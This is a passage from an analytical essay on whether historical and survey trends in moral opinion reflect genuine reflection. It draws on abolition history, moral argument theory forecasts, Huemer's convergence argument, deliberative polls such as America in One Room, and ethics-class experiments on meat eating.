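The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson rejects the contrast between argument and pressure. She thinks that argument among the powerful is itself biased, and that resistance from the people under their power can correct that bias. If argument and pressure are instead rival explanations, then the more pressure achieved, the less reflection can explain.

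One of Elizabeth Anderson's examples is Nicolas de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment philosopher who opposed slavery. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she notes that he wanted equal rights for women immediately, because denying them was a violation. He agreed that slavery also violated rights, but his plan would have made most slaves wait decades for freedom. According to Tam's summary, Condorcet imagined that freed slaves would form vengeful mobs and that the plantations would collapse. He lived far from the slaves, and thinking harder on his own would probably not have shown him his mistake.

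Slaveholders in the American South claimed that their slaves were better off than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south to become slaves. The escapes were acts of resistance and also evidence against the slaveholders' claim. Boycotts, strikes and mass petitions also make it difficult for the powerful to carry on without answering. Anderson compares these techniques to blinding in drug trials, which makes the results more reliable without guaranteeing that they are true. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) applies the idea to the period after emancipation, when freed people's disputes over the terms of their work helped to shape what others understood by freedom.

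Tam objects that the British campaign does not fit this account. Most of its members were white Britons. Former slaves such as Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano took part, but they were few, and people enslaved in the colonies could not join on equal terms. Tam also argues that the British public already knew slavery was wrong, so there was no moral error to correct.

The objection about participation is strong for the campaign inside Britain but weaker for the empire as a whole, because HistPhil counts resistance by enslaved people among the causes of abolition. Mistakes like Condorcet's count against the argument that there was no error to correct. People can know that slavery is wrong and still misjudge how urgently it has to end, as the Commons perhaps did when it accepted the word "gradually".

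Anderson's view supports the tracking assumption more than the other accounts do. It suggests that *q*, the probability that opinion moved in the direction of reflection, is higher where the people who suffer under a norm can contest it than where they have been silenced, as in Germany after 1933. If *q* were 0.8 on openly contested issues and 0.4 on the rest, a forecaster with a backtest score of 90% would be right about endorsement 74% of the time on contested issues and 42% of the time on the others. Researchers could sort issues by whether those people were able to contest the norm before running a backtest, without deciding which outcomes were right.

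They would still need some moral judgement for this sorting, because groups with opposing interests can all resist. In 1792, according to *The Breakthrough 1787–92*, journeymen carpenters in Liverpool discussed pulling down abolitionists' houses if the trade ended. The carpenters had little power and probably feared for their livelihoods. The enslaved plainly had the greater claim, but counting protesters would not show that. Anderson's account is also of little use for beings who can't organise resistance, such as infants and animals.

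### Whether abolition could have failed

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition might never have happened. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours published a podcast episode with Brown that includes an argument for this view. Slavery existed in many civilisations, and people in many of them questioned it, but a lasting and successful movement against it arose only once. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent movements.

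However, the Industrial Revolution also began only once. If industrialisation makes abolition likely, as Figueroa and Fouka's results suggest it might, one would expect a single movement, because its success would spread before another could arise independently. The evidence therefore fits both views.

According to HistPhil, nobody at the time could have predicted how fast the movement would spread. A forecaster in 1787 who gave emancipation a 20% chance by 1838 may have judged the odds correctly, but a backtest would rank her below someone who said 95%. One outcome is not enough to distinguish skill from luck. If the campaign had failed, a model that predicted another century of slavery would have scored highest.

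Later abolitions elsewhere add few independent cases. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that direct British efforts eliminated about 80% of the Atlantic slave trade. Brazil began to enforce its ban on slave imports in 1850 and Cuba in 1867, both under British coercion. A backtest that scored those two changes as separate successes would mostly test whether a model could predict British foreign policy. Britain's role also counts against the view, held by some moral realists, that the worldwide rejection of slavery was a convergence of different societies on a moral truth.

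## Forecasting opinion from the arguments on each side

The evidence about the effect of arguments is better for recent moral issues than for the British campaign against slavery. A group of researchers, mostly at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, measures which side of an issue has the more widely acceptable arguments and uses this to forecast survey answers. Their work is the best evidence that the content of arguments affects which way opinion moves. A forecaster using Zaller's model of party cues, by contrast, can ignore that content.

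### Moral argument theory

The researchers' account, moral argument theory, takes from psychology the idea that moral arguments appeal to a small number of concerns. Harm, fairness and liberty are about what happens to individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity are about the group and its traditions. When psychologists ask people which concerns matter to their moral judgements, liberals mostly choose the first three, and conservatives give weight to all six. An argument about harm can therefore persuade almost anyone, but an argument about purity will persuade mainly conservatives.

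In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested this by giving 375 people moral arguments for a position on nine issues. The results supported the theory. Conservatives responded to arguments from authority, loyalty and purity, and everyone responded to arguments about individuals. Earlier experiments of this kind had mixed results.

On most issues, the two sides rely on different concerns. Supporters of same-sex marriage usually appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents to purity and authority. In the theory's terms, the supporters have an argument advantage, because more people accept the kind of argument they use.

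*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses a computational model to show how this could produce a trend. Suppose that a country has 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, and that half of each group holds the opinion with the advantage. Everyone hears an argument from one randomly chosen person. An argument for the other side normally changes a listener's mind 10% of the time, but only 4% of the time if the listener is a liberal who holds the advantaged opinion. Of the 500 liberals without that opinion, 250 hear a case for it and 25 switch. Of the 500 liberals who hold it, 250 hear a case against it and 10 switch. The number of liberals with the advantaged opinion therefore rises from 500 to 515.

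Among conservatives, 25 people switch in each direction, so the number holding each opinion doesn't change at first. In the next round, slightly more than half of the arguments they hear favour the advantaged opinion, because more liberals now hold it. Conservatives then start to shift towards it too, initially by a net of less than one person per round.

### From ratings to a forecast

The researchers measure the advantage by showing raters a question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. Each rater answers yes or no and ticks the arguments on a list that justify the answer, for example that otherwise "someone acts unfairly". The rater then ticks the arguments that people on the other side would use.

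*How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) counts four kinds of widely accepted argument, because it separates violence from other harm. If a rater ticks fairness and harm for "yes" but only liberty for "no", the advantage of "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The score is the average over all raters and lies between −1 and 1.

These scores depend little on who the raters are. Eriksson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between liberals' scores and conservatives' scores. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) found similar agreement between men and women, between young and old, and across the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil.

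Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, turn a score into a forecast by assuming that

change in log odds per unit of time = *α* + *β* × argument advantage.

The odds are the share of people who hold an opinion divided by the share who do not, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Using log odds keeps every forecast between 0% and 100%. The researchers estimated *α* and *β* from past trends on many issues and found *α* to be about zero, so support for an opinion without an advantage should stay roughly the same.

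Acceptance of homosexuality had an advantage of 0.57 in the 2025 study, the largest of any issue there. (Raters in that study scored how well each argument applied, from 0 to 1, instead of ticking it.) Fitting a line through zero to the nine other issues in the same preregistered set, which include divorce and euthanasia, gives a slope of about 0.70 per decade. The theory would therefore predict a change of 0.70 × 0.57 = 0.40 per decade for acceptance of homosexuality.

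If 30% of people accept homosexuality at the start, the odds are 30/70, or 0.43. Multiplying by *e*^0.40, which is 1.49, gives odds of 0.64 after ten years, or 39% acceptance. This forecast has the right direction but is too slow, because the measured change across 50 societies was 0.66 per decade, which would have taken acceptance from 30% to 45%.

### How the American forecasts turned out

The group first tested the theory on past trends, including 44 years of American polling. In Eriksson and colleagues' summary of these tests, opinions with an advantage tended to gain support, and did so faster when the advantage was larger.

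For the 2022 study, the researchers published forecasts for 102 opinions in the General Social Survey before the survey's next results came out. They also checked how well the method would have predicted the 2018 results from data up to 2010. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Forecast | Argument advantage | No change | Past trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|
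| 2010 to 2018, 63 issues | 4.5 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 2021, 60 issues | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| 2021, without 14 issues | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because the raters judged the arguments years after 2010, when they may already have known which ones were gaining support. The 2021 forecasts avoid this problem, but the survey's move to the web that year cut the response rate from 60% to 17%. The 2021 survey also included only 60 of the 102 questions.

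On those 60, the method did slightly better than predicting no change and no better than continuing the past trend. It predicted the right direction on 68% of them, compared with 60% for continuing the past trend.

The errors were largest on questions connected to two events, the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol. When Strimling and colleagues left out 14 such questions, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 76% of the time and beat both alternatives. They had not planned this exclusion, but it is reasonable for testing a theory about slow trends. It is less suitable for studying reflection, because people who changed their minds about the police after the murder may have learned something relevant.

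The method's forecasts about same-sex relations were among its most accurate in 2021, with a mean squared error of 3.7, against 14.9 for a forecast of no change. Acceptance had fallen by 2024, although the method predicts a continued rise. Strimling and colleagues expect the effects of particular events to fade while arguments keep influencing opinion, so on their account a few years of decline need not refute the theory. Their forecasts run to 2030, and comparing them with opinion then will be a better test.

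As with Ghenis's forecasts, always predicting a shift toward the liberal side would have given much the same results about direction. On 90 of the 108 issues that Eriksson and colleagues examined, the opinion with the advantage was also more common among liberals.

### Thirty-three issues in 94 societies

The 2025 study extended the test to 94 societies, using two international survey programmes that began in the 1980s. The researchers had 965 people in the United States and Greece rate the arguments on 33 issues, and the two countries' ratings agreed almost perfectly.

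The researchers preregistered the main test for 25 of the issues, although the opinion data already existed. The correlation between argument advantage and opinion change was 0.87 on ten issues from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and 0.54 on fifteen from the International Social Survey Programme. On all 33 issues it was 0.63, so argument advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation in how opinion moved. Opinion also moved faster towards the side with the argument advantage in societies that gave more weight to harm and fairness relative to the other concerns.

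Counting only the direction of each change gives a weaker result. Excluding three issues where the advantage or the change rounds to zero, opinion moved towards the advantaged side on 19 of 30. It did so on 13 of the 16 issues about sex, marriage, abortion and gender roles, but on only 6 of the other 14. Four of the eight failures in the second group had an advantage smaller than 0.1 in either direction, which is probably too small to mean much. Without those four, the theory was still right on only 6 of 10 issues.

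Unlike the correlations, these counts don't reflect the size of each change, but they suggest that much of the theory's success comes from one worldwide change, the relaxation of rules about sex and the family. That change could have a separate cause, such as the decline of religion.

The clearest failure was on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Equal rights had an advantage of 0.47, yet support for them fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people worried about the consequences of growing migration, a concern the theory does not cover. Acceptance of parents beating their children also rose slightly in the 35 countries with data, although the arguments favoured rejecting it.

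### Whether the people who moved had reflected

If moral argument theory is right, reflection partly caused these trends. A man who accepts same-sex marriage because he comes to think the ban is unfair has changed his mind by weighing a reason. The theory therefore supports the tracking assumption more than an explanation from party cues does.

But the conservatives in the model find arguments on the two sides equally persuasive, and they drift towards the advantaged opinion only because they hear more arguments for it. If liberals had first adopted that opinion out of loyalty to a leader, conservatives would have followed in the same way.

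Some arguments may also spread because they are safe to say aloud, a result of what Kuran calls preference falsification. If people who object on purity grounds to unmarried couples living together expect ridicule, they will keep quiet while others talk freely about liberty. The opinion with the argument advantage can then win, as the theory predicts, even though nobody has found one argument better than another.

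Another possibility is that people's concerns change. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* predicts that norms will shift if people start to prioritize individuals more relative to the group, and mentions several proposed causes of such a shift, including the worldwide spread of cultural scripts. The 2025 data fit this explanation too. An advantage in arguments from loyalty, authority and purity correlated at −0.65 with opinion change, about as strong as the positive correlation for the other concerns. So opinion may have moved because fairness appealed to people, or because religious authority lost influence over them.

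One way to look for reflection is to check whether people who discuss politics more often hold different views. Eriksson and colleagues did this using the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Among liberals, discussing politics one standard deviation more often was associated with 13% higher odds of holding the advantaged opinion. If 60% of liberals held it on average, about 63% of those who discussed politics that much more often would hold it. Among conservatives, the General Social Survey showed no link between discussing politics and holding the advantaged opinion, and in the election survey those who discussed politics more held it slightly less often.

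Talkative conservatives did not move the same way as talkative liberals, as they should have if discussion made people reflect and reflection led everyone to the same answer. According to the theory, this is because conservatives accept arguments on both sides, and these largely cancel out. Alternatively, talkative liberals may have a better idea of what other liberals think and conform to it. Eriksson and colleagues reply that conformity should then make talkative conservatives more conservative, and they found little sign of that. They also found that the link among liberals was stronger on issues where the argument advantage was larger, but those may be the issues on which everyone knows the liberal position. They controlled for factors including education and media use, but accept that something else could still explain the pattern.

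#### Harm as a strategic argument

People do not always give their real reasons. *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes seven studies by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues with 3,431 Americans, mostly on whether sex work should be legal. Supporters and opponents both said harm was very important to their position, but how much people cared about harm in general did not predict which side they took. Concern for fairness predicted support, and concern for purity predicted opposition. The pattern was the same for abortion.

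In two of the studies, participants read that legalising sex work would either increase or reduce harm. Opponents rated harm as highly important when they read that legalisation would increase it, but those who read that it would reduce harm rated harm as less important and emphasised other concerns. In two further studies, Republicans and Democrats thought that arguments about harm would work best on their political opponents.

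These results count against treating the arguments people give as the cause of their opinions. They are less damaging to moral argument theory, which requires only that arguments sometimes change some people's minds. Strimling and colleagues accept that intuition often shapes moral judgements, but they see no reason why intuitions would push a whole population in one direction. A speaker can persuade a listener with an insincere argument if the listener takes it seriously. Fairness, which did predict people's views of sex work, is also one of the concerns the theory relies on.

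Still, the participants who gave harm less weight when it counted against them did not weigh evidence well. If listeners generally behave like this, arguments about harm will mostly persuade people who have not yet taken a side.

Eriksson and colleagues also respond to the suspicion that raters merely describe whichever side is winning. Raters on both sides of an issue agree about which arguments apply, and their ratings predicted later changes. This makes it unlikely that each rater simply favours her own side, but both sides may have learned from the same public debate. After decades of campaigning, even opponents of same-sex marriage know that its supporters appeal to fairness. No one has directly tested whether the advantages are stable over time, so it is unknown whether raters in 1975 would have given the same scores.

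#### What the ratings leave out

The ratings also measure only whether a kind of argument applies to a position, not whether the argument is good. The Rwandan station claimed that Tutsi civilians were plotting with the rebels. The plot did not exist, but a rater could still correctly tick "harm" because the broadcasters appealed to it. A false claim about harm would therefore affect a forecast based on these ratings in the same way as a true one.

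Even if people responded only to true claims, one disagreement would remain. The theory assumes that more people accept arguments about harm, fairness and liberty than arguments about purity or authority, and it predicts that opinion will follow the more popular concerns. Whether reflection would move opinion the same way depends on whether purity and authority deserve any weight. A secular liberal will probably say that people would give them up if they thought longer. A religious conservative may answer that a better informed person would know what God wants and would give authority more weight. Both can accept every figure in the surveys, so the trends cannot settle this disagreement.

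### Huemer's argument from convergence

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that societies have become more liberal because liberal values are objectively correct. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes needless coercion and violence. He points to the decline of slavery, torture, conquest and racial segregation, and to the spread of democracy and votes for women. Europe's yearly murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3 today.

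Huemer's opponents say that evolution and culture explain our moral beliefs, so we have no reason to think those beliefs are true. He replies that genes change far too slowly to explain the end of racial segregation in the 1960s. Culture can change quickly, but calling the change cultural does not explain why it went in this direction. The growth of industry might explain the end of slavery, but votes for women, the decline of torture and other changes would then need separate explanations. Huemer finds it hard to believe that unrelated causes produced changes that fit together so well, over centuries and in nearly every society.

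He proposes that a few people in each generation are slightly less biased and notice some of their society's errors. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, because that was too far from the norms of his time. Once a society has accepted one reform, later reformers can notice errors that earlier ones missed. Reformers tend to win because they argue better and are more likely to be writers or leaders. A talented writer who favours tolerance of homosexuality will have more influence than a steel worker who opposes it.

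Huemer says that this account could work even if genes and culture determined almost all of almost everyone's moral beliefs. Opinion could then move toward what people would endorse on reflection, as the tracking assumption requires, even if hardly anyone had reflected. Similarly, most people are right about the age of the Earth because they trust geologists. If Huemer is right, evidence that people conform does not by itself show that *q* is low.

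It is hard to show that the reformers are reliable. Huemer argues that people who see through a society's errors must be less biased than average. That is plausible if the society is wrong and they are right. But the Nazis also rejected many of their society's norms and thought they had seen through its errors. The writer in Huemer's example would also have just as much influence if he were mistaken.

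#### Explanations without moral facts

Antirealists, who deny that moral facts exist independently of what people think, have offered other explanations of the trend. The simplest is that societies copied each other. In Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a character in a dialogue notes that important people in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear ties, which does not show that ties are objectively correct. Societies did not adopt liberal values independently either. For example, governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, after a war that had affected many of them.

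The changes also influenced one another. Campaigners for women's rights and for racial equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights, so it is not very surprising that both movements succeeded. Many societies also grew richer, better educated and more dependent on trade over the same period, and similar conditions create similar problems of cooperation. For example, people who have to deal with strangers of other religions have a practical reason to tolerate them.

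Moral argument theory provides another possible answer to Huemer's question about why the changes fit together. His liberal values closely resemble harm, fairness and liberty, the concerns that nearly everyone accepts. If arguments that appeal to these concerns persuade more people, opinion will drift in a liberal direction on many issues at once, whether or not liberalism is true. Huemer could reply that nearly everyone accepts these concerns because they are correct. But support for immigrants' rights has fallen, even though he says it is hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal.

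Some antirealist explanations involve reflection, such as the explanation that people dislike inconsistency. A woman who condemns dog fighting but eats meat from factory farms may change her mind about the farms when a friend asks her what the difference is. She would have reasoned her way to a new opinion whether or not there are moral facts. For a developer who aims at idealized endorsement, how many people changed their minds this way matters more than whether Huemer is right about moral facts. However, she could also resolve the inconsistency by deciding that dog fighting is acceptable.

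### A test of whether moral change has a direction

Huemer relies on examples, and a critic can suspect him of choosing the ones that fit. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, outlines a more systematic test. He imagines scoring each culture from −1 to +1 on 26 values, such as racial equality. If values change at random, the scores should wander without settling. If societies tend to improve morally, cultures that start far from the correct score should move towards it over the centuries, and those already close should stay there or soon return.

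Researchers would survey many cultures over several centuries, looking for values that cultures rarely abandon and trends that run the same way everywhere. They would not need to know the correct scores in advance, so they would avoid the circularity of measuring progress by present values. Schwitzgebel says the survey would be difficult to do well, and he has not carried it out.

A reader of Schwitzgebel's post pointed out that random change can look like progress if it has momentum. Suppose a value that rose in one decade has a 90% chance of rising in the next. After one rise, the chance of three more in a row is 0.9³, or 73%, compared with 12.5% if each decade were a coin toss. A long trend in one society is therefore weak evidence of a preferred direction. Schwitzgebel agrees and suggests comparing cultures, since momentum alone should carry separate cultures in different directions.

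The 2025 study of 94 societies is a small version of that comparison. When the researchers split the societies at random into two halves, the pattern of change in one half always resembled that in the other, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.95. Changes in an earlier period also correlated with changes in a later one, at 0.66. Separate random walks would not easily produce these correlations. But the data cover only about four decades, and the societies were in constant contact, so momentum in a few influential countries could have spread to the rest.

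A longer study of more isolated cultures could deal with that objection, but not with the one Schwitzgebel calls "Capitalist Dominance". If societies with certain values grow richer and more powerful, others will copy them or lose to them, and the survey will find trends towards those values in almost every culture, even if those values are not morally better. Researchers would then have to find out whether people kept the values because they thought them right or because they brought wealth and power.

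## What changes when people deliberate or study an argument

Researchers can also try to observe the effect of reflection directly, by giving people information and time to think and then asking for their opinion again. They don't need the tracking assumption, because they aren't inferring the effect of reflection from a historical trend. But they must assume that a weekend of discussion or an ethics class is close enough to the long, well-informed reflection in the definition of idealized endorsement.

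### How a deliberative poll works

In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a random sample about some policies and then bring its members together, usually for a long weekend. Participants read arguments for and against each proposal, discuss them in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end, they answer the original questions again. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys but doesn't attend the event, so that researchers can separate the event's effect from that of news in the same period.

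Unlike jurors, the participants don't have to reach agreement. They never vote in front of each other, and they give their final answers in a confidential questionnaire.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, a deliberative poll of 526 registered voters from across the United States, held in Dallas in September 2019. Another 844 voters formed the control group. Both groups rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of these, the parties started far apart, with many Democrats at one end of the scale and many Republicans at the other. The table gives average ratings for seven of the 26.

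| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to stay | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
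| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The control group's views hardly changed. Among the participants, the parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, but not always because each moved towards the other. On immigration, Republicans moved a long way towards the Democrats, who became slightly more certain of their own view. On the savings bond and the minimum wage, most of the movement was among Democrats. Democratic support for the bond fell from 62% to 21% after participants brought up its cost and the size of the national debt.

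This pattern is hard to explain as a drift towards whatever sounds most generous. A forecaster could do well in the backtests of survey answers by always predicting a liberal shift, but that rule would have failed on the economic proposals in Dallas.

### Group pressure

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to make groups more extreme. If most members already lean one way, they will mostly hear arguments for that side. They also compare themselves with the others and adjust their views to fit in. If he is right about deliberative polls, participants' final opinions partly reflect conformity.

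Fishkin and colleagues reply that Sunstein's argument applies to ordinary conversation, and that they designed the event to prevent both effects. They assigned people to groups at random, and the moderators tried to cover the arguments on both sides and keep their own views to themselves. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. The parties mostly converged, which supports the reply, at least on polarization.

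Some convergence would have appeared without deliberation. A person who answers 10 in the first survey can only stay there or come down in the second, so people who start at the ends of the scale tend to look more moderate later. Comparing participants with the control group accounts for this, because control group members at the extremes had the same room to move. Even after accounting for the control group's movement, participants who started at opposite extremes ended up closer together on all 26 proposals.

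But convergence doesn't rule out social influence. Each group of about 13 people spent the whole weekend together, and participants came to like the other party much better. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' rating of Democrats by 14. A Republican might have softened on refugees because of an argument, or because he came to like people who cared about refugees. The questionnaire was confidential, so he didn't have to please them with his answer, but they could still have influenced his opinion.

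One way to separate the two is to check whether people change their minds before they meet anyone. The evidence conflicts. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only information changed their views little. But Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer, who studied citizens' juries, found that jurors' attitudes moved more while they were gathering information and thinking than during the formal discussion.

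*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,173 Americans. Participants read about one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, and later discussed it by text in groups of three. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Those who used the chatbot tended to change their opinion before the discussion, while the others tended to change theirs after it.

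So people can change their minds without a group if something makes them think, but apparently a list of questions is often not enough. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral, but it was still a conversation partner, and seven minutes is very short. Li and colleagues also found that discussions after the chatbot conversations scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of how well people justified their claims and how respectfully they treated objections. A language model did the scoring, and people can still reach a false conclusion in a respectful discussion with well-stated reasons.

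### Who chooses the materials

The organisers of a deliberative poll choose which proposals and arguments the participants consider. In Dallas, experts with opposing views and an advisory committee checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. These checks help prevent slanted material, but material can only be balanced between particular positions, and here these were mostly ones that American politicians were already debating.

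This matters most for the moral errors that make idealized endorsement attractive. Suppose a deliberative poll in London in 1750 had given equal space to those who wanted to expand the slave trade and those who wanted to tax it. The materials would have been balanced by the standards of the day and would have omitted abolition, the only position most people now find defensible. A participant might have thought of it herself, but the procedure would not have made that likely.

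The choice of participants raises a similar problem. The Dallas sample contained only registered voters, so it included no undocumented immigrants, although many participants spoke about undocumented relatives or acquaintances. In Elizabeth Anderson's account of moral progress, resistance from people under others' power corrects biased argument, which implies that second-hand reports are a poor substitute for hearing from those people directly. A critic of immigration could object that people who had lost work to immigrants may have had nobody to speak for them. Organisers can respond to either complaint by inviting more people, but before the deliberation starts they have to decide whose complaint is reasonable.

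### What remained ten months later

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) questioned the participants again in July 2020. They converted the answers to the 26 polarized questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue area | Before | End of the weekend | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
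| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 questions | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the large shifts had disappeared. Less than a third of the shift on immigration remained, and opinion on the economy was almost back where it started. The small overall difference that remained seems to disappear in a comparison with the control group.

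Fishkin and colleagues answer that fading does not matter for public consultation. The organisers want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh, and afterwards people forget, return to their usual friends and news sources, and live through an election campaign. This is a good reply if the participants forgot their reasons, because forgetting an argument is different from finding a mistake in it. But some participants may have reconsidered at home and decided that they had got carried away at the weekend. Researchers could test this by reminding half the participants of the arguments before the later survey. If those people returned to their weekend answers, forgetting would be the better explanation.

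Either way, the result casts some doubt on the tracking assumption. If three days of organised reflection had so little lasting effect on participants' opinions, the occasional reflection people do in ordinary life may contribute little to national trends, unless they keep encountering the arguments for years.

One apparent effect, on voting intentions, did last. In October 2020, 59.5% of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points. The gap in the control group was under four points. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a civic awakening, in which participants followed the campaign more closely and voted more in line with their policy views.

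Part of the gap probably existed before the event. The control group was already more conservative on the policy score by a third of a point, and had more white members and fewer graduates. Fishkin and colleagues show that these differences stayed stable over the year, so dropouts didn't create the gap. They also built a statistical model of voting from the control group's initial characteristics and applied it to the participants. The model predicted most participants' votes well and underestimated support for Biden mainly among those with middling policy scores. Biden's share was 15 points higher among participants than in the control group, but they estimate that the policy shifts during the weekend raised the probability of voting for him by only about two percentage points.

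### Estimating informed opinion from a survey

A cheaper method uses ordinary surveys that include a measure of political knowledge, so nobody has to meet. Larry Bartels, in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), and Scott Althaus, in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), estimated how opinion varies with knowledge among people of the same age, sex, income and so on. They then calculated what the whole population would say if everyone held the opinions of the best-informed people in their own demographic group.

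With a single characteristic, the calculation looks like this. Suppose that 1,000 people answer a question about a new tax.

| Group | Well informed | Of these, in favour | Poorly informed | Of these, in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 people under 40 | 100 | 70% | 300 | 50% |
| 600 people over 40 | 400 | 40% | 200 | 55% |

The survey itself shows 490 people in favour, or 49%. To estimate informed opinion, we give all 400 younger people the 70% support of the well-informed young, and all 600 older people the 40% support of the well-informed old. That makes 280 + 240 = 520 people, or 52%. Counting only the well-informed people in the sample would have given 46%, because most of them are over 40. With many characteristics at once, the table would have too many nearly empty cells, so researchers fit a regression such as

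log odds of support = *a* + *b* × knowledge + *c* × group + *d* × (knowledge × group),

and then set knowledge to its highest value for everyone. The last term allows knowledge to move different groups in different directions, as it does in the example.

Bartels applied the method to six presidential elections and estimated that incumbents did about five points better, and Democrats about two points better, than they would have with fully informed voters. So the effects of ignorance don't simply cancel out across a large electorate, as some political scientists had hoped they would.

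The method assumes that a poorly informed person would come to agree with well-informed people of the same background if she learned what they know. But people who follow politics closely differ from others of the same background in more than knowledge. They may be more ideological, more confident or more interested in status, and no survey measures all of these differences. A quiz about which party controls the Senate is also a poor measure of whether someone knows the facts that bear on a moral question.

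Party loyalty is a more specific threat. In the earlier illustration of Zaller's model, support among attentive Democrats fell from 80% to 40% when their leaders split. The method's estimate of informed opinion would show the same fall, although nobody had learned anything about the policy. When the most knowledgeable people also hear the most from their own party, researchers using the method can mistake the influence of party leaders for the effect of knowledge.

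### Students and the ethics of eating meat

Participants in deliberative polls consider many arguments. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer studied the effect of a single argument, that the pleasure of eating meat can't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. Before the study, Cokelet and Singer, a well-known defender of vegetarianism, expected students to buy less meat after a class on the subject, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

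For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,143 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch an advocacy film. The other did the same with an argument for giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the first group and 29% of the second agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical.

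In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) repeated the class with 730 students and showed the film in only about half of the discussion groups. In both studies, university records showed what some students had bought on campus. The table gives the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat.

| Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
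| First study, meat class | 52% | 45% |
| First study, charity class | 52% | 52% |
| Follow-up, meat class with film | 51% | 37% |
| Follow-up, meat class without film | 50% | 47% |
| Follow-up, students not in the classes | 52% | 53% |

Schwitzgebel was wrong about purchases. Many students seem to have eaten meat a little less often, though hardly anyone became a vegetarian. The records cover only 495 students in the first study and 113 of those taught in the second. The researchers also gave students in the first study a $10 restaurant voucher, and 90% of those who used it bought meat, whichever class they had taken.

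The researchers suggest that the class might have worked through the argument and the facts, through emotion, or through social influence. In the first study, every instructor who taught the meat class was a vegetarian. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong ranged from 27% among one instructor's students to 59% among another's, although all the students had read the same article.

The follow-up makes the argument look more important. Agreement rose from 37% to 56% without the film and from 35% to 51% with it, so shocking pictures were not necessary to change what students said. Most instructors this time were not vegetarians, and their students also bought less meat. The film may still have mattered for behaviour, since the drop in the table for students who did not see it could be due to chance, and a drop across purchases of all sizes only just passed the usual statistical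 test.

Social influence was most obvious when the instructors invited students to pledge not to eat factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The instructors left the room and the pledge was anonymous, but the share who signed ranged across groups from 5% to 79%. In one group, a student stood up and announced that they would sign, which seemed to encourage the others.

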